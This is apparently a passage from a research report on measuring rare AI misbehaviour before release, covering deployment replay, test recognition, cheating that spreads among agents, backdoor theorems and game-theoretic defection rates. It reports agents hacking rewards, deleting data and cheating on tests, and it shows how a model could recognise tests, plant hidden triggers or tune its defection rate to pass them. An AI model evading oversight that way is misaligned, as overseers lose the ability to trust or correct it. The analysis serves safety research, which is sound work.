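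The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software used to run the model in tests and in the product, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulation, even though they cannot stop users from changing their habits. However, the result comes from successive models in one product, whose users had little reason to do anything very different. Williams and colleagues warn that it does not show the method would work if a new model were suddenly much more capable. Even under a single model, rates drifted from week to week, often by more than they changed between neighbouring releases. Updates to the product's instructions may explain some of that drift, but the researchers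 now think it would have been better to use only the most recent conversations.

Agents are harder to replay than chats because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and programs that have since changed. Running an untested model on the live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' responses, drawing on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had little information. The error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

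OpenAI has since used this method before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, replayed the same 54,218 Codex tasks (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misconduct, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Using the same tasks makes the comparison fairer, but it does not make either rate accurate for customers' use, and OpenAI presents the result mainly as evidence about internal use. The simulation was also less convincing this time, fooling the judge in 42.6% of comparisons.

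### How rare a behaviour can a replay reveal?

Counting a known kind of misbehaviour is easier than noticing a new one. Williams and colleagues preregistered the prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's real traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. To get this threshold, they assumed that their automated audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new types and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold θ is the rate at which

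P(fewer than 10 cases in N conversations) = 0.05/10 = 0.005

The number of cases of a rare behaviour nearly follows a Poisson distribution. To be confident of seeing at least ten cases, while allowing for ten types of behaviour at once, a tester needs an expected count of about 20. This takes N ≈ 20/θ conversations, where θ is the behaviour's rate. The exact threshold rate was 0.00286%, which implies about 700,000 conversations and matches the size of the GPT-5.4 sample. A 95% chance of seeing a single case of one type would require only about 105,000 conversations, roughly one-seventh as many.

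Those 700,000 conversations were real and were collected after the release. By the same rules, a simulation built on 200,000 conversations has a threshold of about 0.01%. Anthropic's upper limit for the rate of concealed rule-breaking in early versions of Mythos Preview, one in 100,000, is well below both thresholds. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain seven cases on average, and the chance of there being at least ten would be about 17%.

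The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found nothing new, as predicted, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that ten cases of a behaviour are enough for the audit to detect it. The only evidence for this assumption is one retrospective test, in which the researchers reran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking. The audit would have detected calculator hacking before release, but that behaviour was fairly common, so the test provides little evidence about behaviours near the ten-case threshold.

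For categories the grader already covers, OpenAI puts the lowest measurable rate at about one case in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues expect a simulation of a million conversations to miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million, and the chance of it appearing is roughly 10%. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting for the bias. They add that even this would fail if the danger comes from a new ability that the model has no occasion to use in old conversations.

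### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A trigger can also be a feature of the test itself, such as a tidy exam format. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are to GPT-5.2. They gave a fresh copy of the model the full record of a session and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also used monitors to check the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for any statement that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it is being overseen or graded.

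| Source of the sessions | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
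| AIME (school mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

Scheming here means that a model covertly pursues its own aim, and reward hacking means that it exploits a flaw in the grading to pass. In every conventional test, the copy of GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9% of the sessions as tests, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also mistook about 5% of real traffic for a test, often when users were trying the model out or asking for help with schoolwork.

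A policy might defect only on inputs it classifies as real. If it classified them as accurately as this copy did, its trigger set would include about 95% of real traffic, but only about one of the 10,000 scheming tests and probably none of the 3,000 SWE-Bench sessions. Adding more tests of the same kind would barely help detect it. In the simulation, about 95% of inputs would again be in the trigger set, so the policy would defect there at close to its real rate. Making the inputs more realistic would therefore help far more than adding to their number when testing for this kind of trigger.

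These figures show that a model could use the cues, but not that GPT-5.2 does. The copy read finished sessions and answered a direct question, whereas a model during a task would have to think to ask the question and then act on the answer. Spoken awareness was also much less consistent than recognition. Nearly all of the 26.8% for scheming tests came from one large set about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the rate was 43.7%. In most other sets it was under 5%.

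There is some evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. The monitors judged that metagaming influenced the model's decisions far more in alignment tests than in real traffic, although a monitor reading a chain of thought can't establish what caused a decision. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, make the stronger claim that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests on current models.

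Similar percentages for real and simulated traffic also don't prove that no model could tell them apart. In a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one reply suggests that models mention being tested when a tool throws an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and that they did so slightly less often in the simulation because it had fewer such surprises. If so, the difference matters, because the paper notes that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. The GPT-6 Astra results are less reassuring. OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither Astra nor its predecessor had voiced suspicion, Astra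 still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

Making tests look real may also fail to expose a model that never has to recognise a test. The essay *Deployment Awareness* describes a model that behaves well by default and defects only when it is confident that a situation is real, perhaps in 1% of its uses. Replayed conversations would expose this model if its confidence came from details that a user had typed, because the replay contains the same details, but not if it relied on something a replay lacks, such as a live connection to a bank.

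### Testing without the private data

Outside auditors cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting researchers publish their transcripts. Williams and colleagues had three newer models respond to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. Testing on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

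Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the exercise to five models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at close to its real rate, although the conversations predate the behaviour. But in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, including lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so they poorly represent long coding sessions.

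Auditors usually can't see a model's chain of thought, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which was not a statistically significant difference. An auditor could therefore use WildChat to estimate roughly how common ordinary misconduct is in a chat product. But with 100,000 samples, a behaviour has to occur in about three of every 100,000 replies for the auditor to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

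Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking high-stakes misconduct in artificial scenarios, gave almost the same order for the 11 models that appeared in both rankings. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may carry a signal about serious misconduct, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults. If the second explanation is right, a good score on either test would be weak evidence about rare failures.

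### When one agent's failure causes another's

All of these measurements treat each conversation as separate, but companies increasingly run agents in teams, where one agent's output becomes another's input. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on how this affects cheating, using about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents got programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The rules allowed them to submit honest code or report the fault, but not to write code specially to pass the faulty test.

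When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, which were labelled accepted if the code had passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

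Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so how much cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

It also depends on the model and on small details of the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Telling gpt-5.6-luna agents in a single sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, even though each worked alone, with no teammate to copy. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often such a chain would start in ordinary work.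 The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* does describe a real case in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread between agents through a message board. It cautions that the strength of the effect is unclear, because the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

A rate measured on single agents can therefore be far too low for a team. Suppose each agent in a team of 16 has a 0.1% chance of cheating unprompted. Once one cheats, each of the others follows with probability 94%. The chance that at least one agent cheats unprompted is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, and nearly the whole team then follows. Each agent's overall chance of cheating is therefore about 1.5%, which is fifteen times the rate for an agent working alone and five times the 0.3% upper bound calculated from 1,000 clean tests on single agents.

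Testing 1,000 agents in teams would not make a cheat more likely to appear. The chance of seeing at least one is 63% whether the agents work alone or in teams, because one agent still has to cheat first. But if a cheat did occur in a team, the company would see it spread. If none occurred, the independent units would be the roughly 63 teams, and by the rule of three the result would be compatible with outbreaks in up to nearly 5% of teams.

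## What can no behavioural test establish?

Replaying real conversations and running more of them can make tests more informative, but some limits remain for any tester who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Several papers state these limits as theorems. How much the theorems imply about real models depends on their assumptions, and a few of the published proofs have gaps.

### Two models with the same transcript

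Suppose one coding assistant always writes secure code, and a second behaves identically except on its trigger set, where it always defects. If none of the company's test tasks falls in the trigger set, both assistants produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, and no analysis of the transcript can determine which one wrote it. When the company draws m tasks at random, each with probability ε of falling in the trigger set, this happens with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ.

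Any approval rule that rarely rejects safe models must therefore often approve unsafe ones. If a rule approves the first assistant with probability at least 1 − α, it approves the second with probability at least

(1 − ε)ᵐ − α

With 1,000 tests, a trigger mass of one in 10,000 and α = 0.05, the company approves the unsafe assistant at least 85% of the time. This holds for every decision rule, including one that looks for subtle changes of style in the harmless outputs, because the example has no such changes. To improve its chances, the company can run more tests, aim them better or examine something other than outputs. A real model's harmless outputs may also differ slightly from a safe model's, which could help the company detect it.

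### How wrong the estimate must be

Srivastava turned this argument into a bound on how accurately anyone can estimate the risk in use. Measure harm from 0 to 1, and let the loss gap L be the difference between the average harm on trigger inputs and on other inputs. If other inputs cause no harm, the first assistant's risk in use is 0 and the second's is δL. However the tester turns m random tests into an estimate, the expected error for at least one of the two assistants is at least

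(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

In the proof, the two assistants produce identical transcripts whenever the tests miss the trigger set. The tester then has to give both the same estimate, which cannot be close to both 0 and δL.

Suppose ε is one in a million, δ is 0.1, L is 1 and the company runs 100,000 tests. The tests miss the trigger set with probability 0.905, so the error is at least 0.0226. A tester who ran no tests and always answered 0.05, halfway between the two possible risks, would be wrong by exactly 0.05 either way. The bound therefore seems consistent with 100,000 tests halving the error.

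In fact they barely reduce it. Srivastava's proof counts an error only when the estimate lies on the wrong side of the midpoint, and then counts it as δL/2. But the distances from any estimate to 0 and to δL always add up to at least δL, and using this fact doubles the bound. For two known candidates, the best possible error also has an exact formula. The tester should answer δL after seeing a defection and, after a clean run, give the number that makes the expected error equal for both assistants. With s = (1 − ε)ᵐ, that error is

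δL · s/(1 + s)

In the example it is 0.0475, only 5% better than the blind guess.

| Tests m | Chance of missing the trigger set | Srivastava's lower bound | Best achievable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.023 | 0.0475 |
| 1 million | 37% | 0.0092 | 0.027 |
| 3 million | 5% | 0.0012 | 0.0047 |

The errors are large only because triggers are 100,000 times as common in use as in tests. If triggers were equally rare in both, the second assistant's risk would be one in a million, and an estimate of zero would be almost right. The theorem takes δ and ε as given and does not show that any real model has such a gap.

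It also covers assistants that defect only some of the time. If the second assistant defects on a trigger input with probability q, and L is now the harm of one defection, then εq replaces ε and δqL replaces δL. A low q makes the behaviour harder to catch but also reduces the harm it does. The proof of Srivastava's own extension to partial differences is faulty because it assumes that outputs on trigger inputs differ by at least a certain amount and then treats that amount as a maximum.

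### How much can behaviour change between tests and use?

A model with a fixed policy can behave differently in use than in tests only if it receives different inputs. The standard measure of this difference is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If V is the distance between the distributions of everything the model receives in tests and in use, its defection rate in use can exceed its rate in tests by at most V.

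*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a looser version of this bound, √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the cues available to the model and whether it is in a test. The paper's main theorem concerns models that can recognise tests, but it restates the two-model argument because it assumes that two policies agree on everything the tests can reach and differ elsewhere.

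Adding V to the rule of three gives a rough upper limit on the rate in use after n clean tests:

3/n + V

To bound the defection rate in use at one in 10,000, the company needs V to be smaller than one in 10,000, however many tests it runs. This is very hard to achieve. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, GPT-5.2 classified real and simulated sessions as tests at rates only 0.26 percentage points apart. A policy that relied only on that classification could still defect up to 26 more times per 10,000 sessions in use than in testing.

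### Choosing each test after seeing the last

Human testers rarely pick inputs at random. They try something, read the answer and follow up anything odd. Srivastava proves that for some models this cannot help. Give every possible input a random number between 0 and 1, and let the trigger set be the inputs whose number is below ε. Clean answers to earlier queries then carry no information about the number attached to a new input. However the tester chooses it, the next input hits the trigger set with probability ε, and m queries hit it with probability at most mε. (The model would not need to store a giant table. A polynomial with m random coefficients can generate the numbers, because its values at m − 1 points leave its value at any other point completely open.)

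For testers who adapt in this way, Srivastava's lower bound on the worst-case error is

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers as before, this bound is about 0.0000002, roughly 100,000 times smaller than the bound for random sampling, because it contains ε in place of δ. Srivastava explains that this construction cannot give a larger bound because a trigger set chosen without regard to what users send makes up, on average, the same share ε of every input distribution, including the one in use. The theorem therefore shows that even an ingenious tester cannot find a trigger set that has no pattern, but it does not show that such a set could hide a large risk, since a tester who ran no tests and estimated the risk as zero would typically be wrong by only about one in a million.

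The proof also needs real inputs to be spread over many possibilities, a condition the paper omits. If every customer sent the same input, a tester could send it too and learn the risk exactly, which the theorem as stated rules out.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about regulators who audit web platforms for discrimination. In its setting, the platform may replace its model after the audit, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. If the platform's models are flexible enough to fit any set of answers, the answers the auditor has seen don't constrain the answers to other questions, so no auditing strategy can give a better guarantee than random sampling. In the paper's experiments, models with greater capacity were also harder to audit robustly.

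Both results depend on one answer carrying no information about another. Answers from the assistant with the password habit do carry such information, so a tester who finds one flaw in code that checks passwords will immediately try more code of the same kind.

### Triggers that need a secret

A trigger can be common in use, rare in tests and infeasible to find by a clever search only if real inputs contain something that the tester doesn't know to include. Srivastava's third theorem creates this gap with a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. The model defects when its input contains two strings and the function maps the second to the first. In use, someone who holds the secret supplies such a pair every time, so δ = 1. A tester who picks two random strings of n bits triggers the defection with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

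Srivastava assumes that the tester cannot compute the function, then argues that each of a few obvious strategies fails, but this does not rule out every other strategy. For example, RSA, the best-known candidate for such a function, always maps the number 1 to itself, so a tester could trigger the defection by submitting the pair (1, 1) without knowing any secret. A better-chosen function avoids this problem.

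Cryptography isn't necessary for the gap, although Srivastava calls the gap a computational phenomenon. A model that defects only when it sees a random 128-bit password would also create the gap. A trillion guesses would find the password with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷, and extra computing power doesn't help someone who can only guess. Cryptography matters against stronger testers, because anyone who sees a password in a log can reuse it, and someone with the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) might be able to extract it.

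*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest developer can defeat both kinds of tester in some cases. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour on inputs containing a trigger. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse any decision by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

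Their first theorem applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A tester without the key cannot feasibly find a single input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, even by querying both. Seeing examples of successful altered applications does not help the tester make a new one. The backdoor can also survive further training by the bank.

Under the second theorem, even a tester who has the weights and the training data cannot feasibly tell whether the classifier has a backdoor. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. For random Fourier features, the developer follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Both theorems assume that a developer plants the backdoor and someone later uses the key.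 They therefore give strong reason not to trust models from a hostile supplier, but only weak evidence that ordinary training would produce an undetectable trigger by itself.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender has an easier task if it only has to recognise a trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game between an attacker and a defender:

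1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an ordinary function f that answers yes or no.
2. Chance draws a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger and disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is.

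The trigger must be drawn at random, because if the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions could swap roles and no defence would work.

The result depends on the VC dimension d of the class of functions from which the attacker chooses. This is a measure of the class's flexibility: the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of answers. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with probability 1 minus a constant times dε (or one half, by guessing, if that is higher), so it can almost always win when ε is far below 1/d.

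The defence relearns the function. The defender runs the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that probably none of the answers are altered. The defender then learns a new function from the results and uses that to predict the answer on the suspicious input. After repeating this with fresh samples, the defender takes the majority prediction and flags the input if it differs from the suspect function's answer.

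This defence relies on misbehaviour being rare, with ε far below 1/d, whereas sampling works when ε is above roughly 3/m. There may be a gap between these ranges. If d were 10 billion and the tester could run a million tests, neither method would give a guarantee for a trigger that occurs once in 100 million inputs.

The defence can also take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn. They also prove that general computer circuits have no fast defence if certain cryptographic tools exist. One of these tools is indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with identical behaviour.

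For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, however, there is a defence that requires no learning. An alteration that affects very few inputs has to involve a branch so deep that random inputs seldom reach it, so the defender only has to check how deep the suspicious input goes. This takes one run of the tree, but the defender has to see inside it.

The paper studies backdoors because they resemble deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it sees signs of training and stops when they are missing. The analogy fails in two ways. A deceptively aligned model's trigger arises from its design and training data, rather than being drawn at random. And if ordinary learning produced the bad behaviour, a defence that relearns the function may reproduce it. The paper considers it more promising to examine the model's mechanism and to give the defender the full record of training.

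### Are learned triggers this hard to find?

The theorem on adaptive testing assumes a trigger set without a pattern, and the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues assume a planted key. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a reason to think that training on examples rarely produces either. Suppose an attacker tries to install a trigger rule only by labelling training examples, with the bad response on trigger inputs and normal responses on all others. If this works, the training procedure has learned the rule from the examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore cannot install a rule this way if no feasible procedure can learn it.

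Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on whether the number in a single secret position was in the upper half of its range. The other depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights. After training with 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the first rule with 86–94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. On the second rule, both sets of models performed at chance.

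However, the attacker's models memorised much of their training data for the second rule, reaching 82–87% accuracy on lists they had seen. Training can therefore create a trigger set without a usable pattern, but only as a set of memorised inputs. Real users would seldom send one of these inputs by accident, but an attacker who kept a record of them could send one deliberately.

This result is of limited help to a tester who has seen no defections. Half of all inputs in that experiment were triggers, and the defender received labelled examples of them. The tester has no such examples, and Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining them is the remaining obstacle.

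Learned triggers can also leak, meaning that inputs outside the intended trigger set cause the bad behaviour too. In the experiments in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted triggers also produced harmful responses. A leak like this raises ε and helps an adaptive tester decide what to try next. But the leak can be faint. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the planted trigger was a prompt expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, to see whether it would reveal anything it had memorised. Only one was about Harry Potter, and using it as a prompt would not have set off the backdoor.

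Ordinary training can make a model's behaviour depend on signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro did this to Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with simple supervised fine-tuning. A trigger of this kind has a recognisable meaning, so a tester who thinks of it can search for it. This weakens the claim that a clever search can do no better than chance. It does not affect the two-model argument, which requires only that the tests miss the trigger set and that the model's behaviour on other inputs gives no evidence of the misbehaviour.

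### What access to the weights changes

The two assistants with identical transcripts have different weights. In principle, one could calculate the defection rate exactly from the weights and a description of the inputs, without running any tests. The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ then drops out of the bound, and the remaining limits are computing power and our understanding of how networks work.

Srivastava gives a bound for a tester who has a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity and flags inputs that the model treats as triggers. Let γ be the share of trigger inputs that the probe flags minus the share of other inputs that it flags. To estimate the risk in use to within t, with a failure probability of at most η, the theorem asks for

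(18/(γ²t²)) · ln(12/η)

samples each from the test and deployment distributions. The trigger mass in tests does not appear, so the probe seems to have solved the problem of rarity. In fact, the samples from the deployment distribution have solved it, and Srivastava's other theorems deny these to the tester. Anyone who has them could simply grade the model's outputs. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, with a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, the formula requires about 1.5 million samples of each kind. Averaging the graded harm needs about 18,000.

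The estimator in the theorem is also biased, because the proof drops the weights needed to combine flagged and unflagged inputs. If 10% of real inputs are triggers and all of them cause full harm, the estimate with the same probe settles at about 0.012 instead of 0.10. However, the method's estimate of δ is unbiased. It subtracts the probe's false-positive rate from the share of flagged inputs and divides the result by γ. This could be useful when outputs are hard to grade.

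There is better evidence that weights can reveal what sampling misses. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated how often small networks produce an unusually large output. They did this without running any inputs, by calculating from the weights how the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the neurons' activity change from layer to layer. For events with a probability of around two in a million, their estimates had a typical error below 30% and took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would almost always include no such event. But these networks had random weights and simple random inputs. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem, and expect a solution to require information about how training went.

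For language models, the weights can help a tester find examples that are missing from a clean run. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the backdoor responded only when several particular strings appeared together. The defender started with only the weights, used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers, and checked how the model responded to them. With up to eight strings, the defender could usually learn the rule, though it needed up to about three times as many examples as a defender with perfect labels. With ten, it mostly failed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

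Other methods look for traces of the trigger directly. In the Harry Potter experiment, a score based on the model's internal activity ranked the one relevant text second out of 512. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) examined two small language models without running them. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, a statistic computed from the weights ranked a word or word piece from the trigger phrase first in the vocabulary. One of the two ways Khilar found to defeat the method was to penalise the telltale pattern during training, although the trigger still ranked first in some individual part of each of the eight networks trained this way.

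## What rate would a model choose if it expected to be tested?

The calculations so far treat the defection rate as a fixed property of the model. But a model that had aims and expected to be tested could defect at whatever rate best served those aims. Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to calculate that rate for the coding assistant when the company runs 1,000 tests, expects 10,000 uses and rejects the assistant if it sees a single flaw.

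The analysis does not require the model to have desires or to reason explicitly about tests. The model only has to behave as if it had chosen the best rate, and selection alone can produce that behaviour. In one cited experiment, researchers evolving digital organisms tried to exclude fast replicators by checking replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except the ones being checked.

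### The naive safety argument

Suppose the company thinks its assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned assistant never defects while a misaligned one defects on 1% of tasks. An aligned assistant would always pass 1,000 tests, while a misaligned one would pass with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. By Bayes' rule, a clean run lowers the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

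The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed 1%. If a misaligned assistant defects on 0.1% of tasks, the same clean run leaves a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned. At 0.01% the chance is 48%, barely lower than before testing. The company can't learn from the clean run which of these rates to assume, and a model trying to get released would have good reason to avoid 1%.

If the model can always tell a test from a real task, it doesn't have to defect less often to avoid being caught. It complies in every test and defects in every real task, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars switched to a low-emission mode when their software detected an emissions test. Both kinds of assistant are then certain to pass, so passing leaves the odds even.

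### The best rate when tests look real

Now suppose that tests and real tasks look identical, so the model must use the same rate p for both. Let it gain 1 for each flaw in real use and nothing for a secure program, and nothing at all if the company rejects it. Its expected payoff is the chance of passing n tests times the expected number of flaws in N uses:

(1 − p)ⁿ · pN

A higher p means more flaws after release but a lower chance of release. The derivative with respect to p is

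N(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ · [1 − (n + 1)p]

and it reaches zero, at the maximum, when

p = 1/(n + 1)

With 1,000 tests, the model's best rate is 1 in 1,001, almost exactly the coding assistant's rate in the earlier examples. The model then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, customers receive ten flaws on average. If rejection counts as zero flaws, the expected number is 3.7. The number of uses does not affect the best rate, because it multiplies the expected number of flaws by the same factor at every rate.

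| Tests n | Best rate p | Chance of passing | Expected flaws if released | Expected flaws overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 39% | 909 | 350 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 37% | 99 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 37% | 1 | 0.37 |

More tests hardly change the chance of catching this model. As n grows, the chance of passing settles at 1/e, about 37%, so a company that began with even odds of misalignment is always left with a 27% chance of it after a clean run. The extra tests do make the model defect less, and both expected numbers of flaws fall roughly in proportion to 1/n.

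The last column is also a ceiling. Since p = 1/(n + 1) maximises the product, no other constant rate, deliberate or accidental, lets more flaws through on average. A company that rejects any model that shows a flaw in testing can therefore expect to let through at most about 0.37N/n flaws. (The rule of three gives 30 flaws for 1,000 tests because it concerns a model that has already passed, whereas the 3.7 is an average that includes the cases where testing prevents release.) The ceiling no longer holds if the company keeps retraining until some version passes. Kovařík and colleagues also warn against concluding from their mathematical model that a large enough test set can make the harm arbitrarily small, because tests rarely look exactly like real use and graders do not recognise every kind of harm.

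### Models that cannot remember being tested

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen introduced the game in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024), and all three later worked on the coding example. In game theory, a player with imperfect recall forgets things it knew or did earlier. The standard illustration is the absent-minded driver, from a 1997 paper by Piccione and Rubinstein. In a simplified version, which is the same as the evaluation game with a single test, a driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home, but the exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. He leaves too early if he always turns off and misses his exit if he never does. His best plan is to turn off with probability one half at each exit, which gets him home one time in four.

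A company can impose this kind of forgetting on an AI model by giving every task to a fresh copy with the same memory. The copy knows that the company runs tests, but not whether its current task is one.

Agents that keep notes from one task to the next are harder to handle. The company could hide the number of tests instead, for instance by drawing it at random between 0 and 1,000. Chen and colleagues analyse a case where the model dislikes complying. Its best response is then to defect on the first task, and the company catches it unless the draw was zero. But the company has to release an untested model whenever the draw is zero. If it would refuse to do so, the scheme fails, because there is some last point at which the company might release the model, and a model that remembers its history can defect there with certainty. A company that foresees this can do no better than decide whether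 to release the model based on its prior opinion alone.

### Does the model gain anything from good work?

The calculation assumed that the model is indifferent between writing secure code for customers and being rejected. Kovařík and colleagues let it receive a payoff u for each real task on which it complies, where a flaw is still worth 1. It now maximises

(1 − p)ⁿ · [p + (1 − p)u] · N

and, unless this comes out negative, the best rate is

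p = 1 − n/[(n + 1)(1 − u)]

Setting p to zero gives u = 1/(n + 1), and the model never defects if u is at or above that value. If a model that always complies started defecting with a tiny probability p, it would gain p(1 − u) per use, because some tasks would yield 1 instead of u. But it would lose its release with probability np, and with it u per use. The loss is at least as large as the gain when nu ≥ 1 − u, which is equivalent to u ≥ 1/(n + 1).

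| Payoff u for complying | Best rate p with 1,000 tests | Chance of passing | Expected flaws if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.1% | 0.002% | 109 |
| −0.001 | 0.2% | 14% | 20 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 61% | 5 |
| 0.001 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 |

A small change in u determines whether testing works by catching the model or by restraining it, which Chen and colleagues call the screening effect and the disciplining effect. Their main analysis assumes the worst case, a model that would rather be rejected than comply (negative u). Such a model has to defect fairly often to benefit from release, so its chance of passing falls towards zero as tests are added. In an appendix, they show that if the model prefers complying to being rejected, a finite number of tests is enough to make it comply every time. If complying is worth 1% as much to the model as defecting, 99 tests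 are enough.

They also find that a company willing to accept some bad work can do better with a lenient rule. A model that gains nine times as much from a flaw as it loses by complying can comply on up to 90% of tasks before its losses outweigh its gains. If the company commits to releasing any model whose compliance rate over many tests reaches a threshold slightly below 90%, this model will comply just often enough to qualify. The rule would be a poor choice for security flaws, but it might suit tasks where a bad result does little harm.

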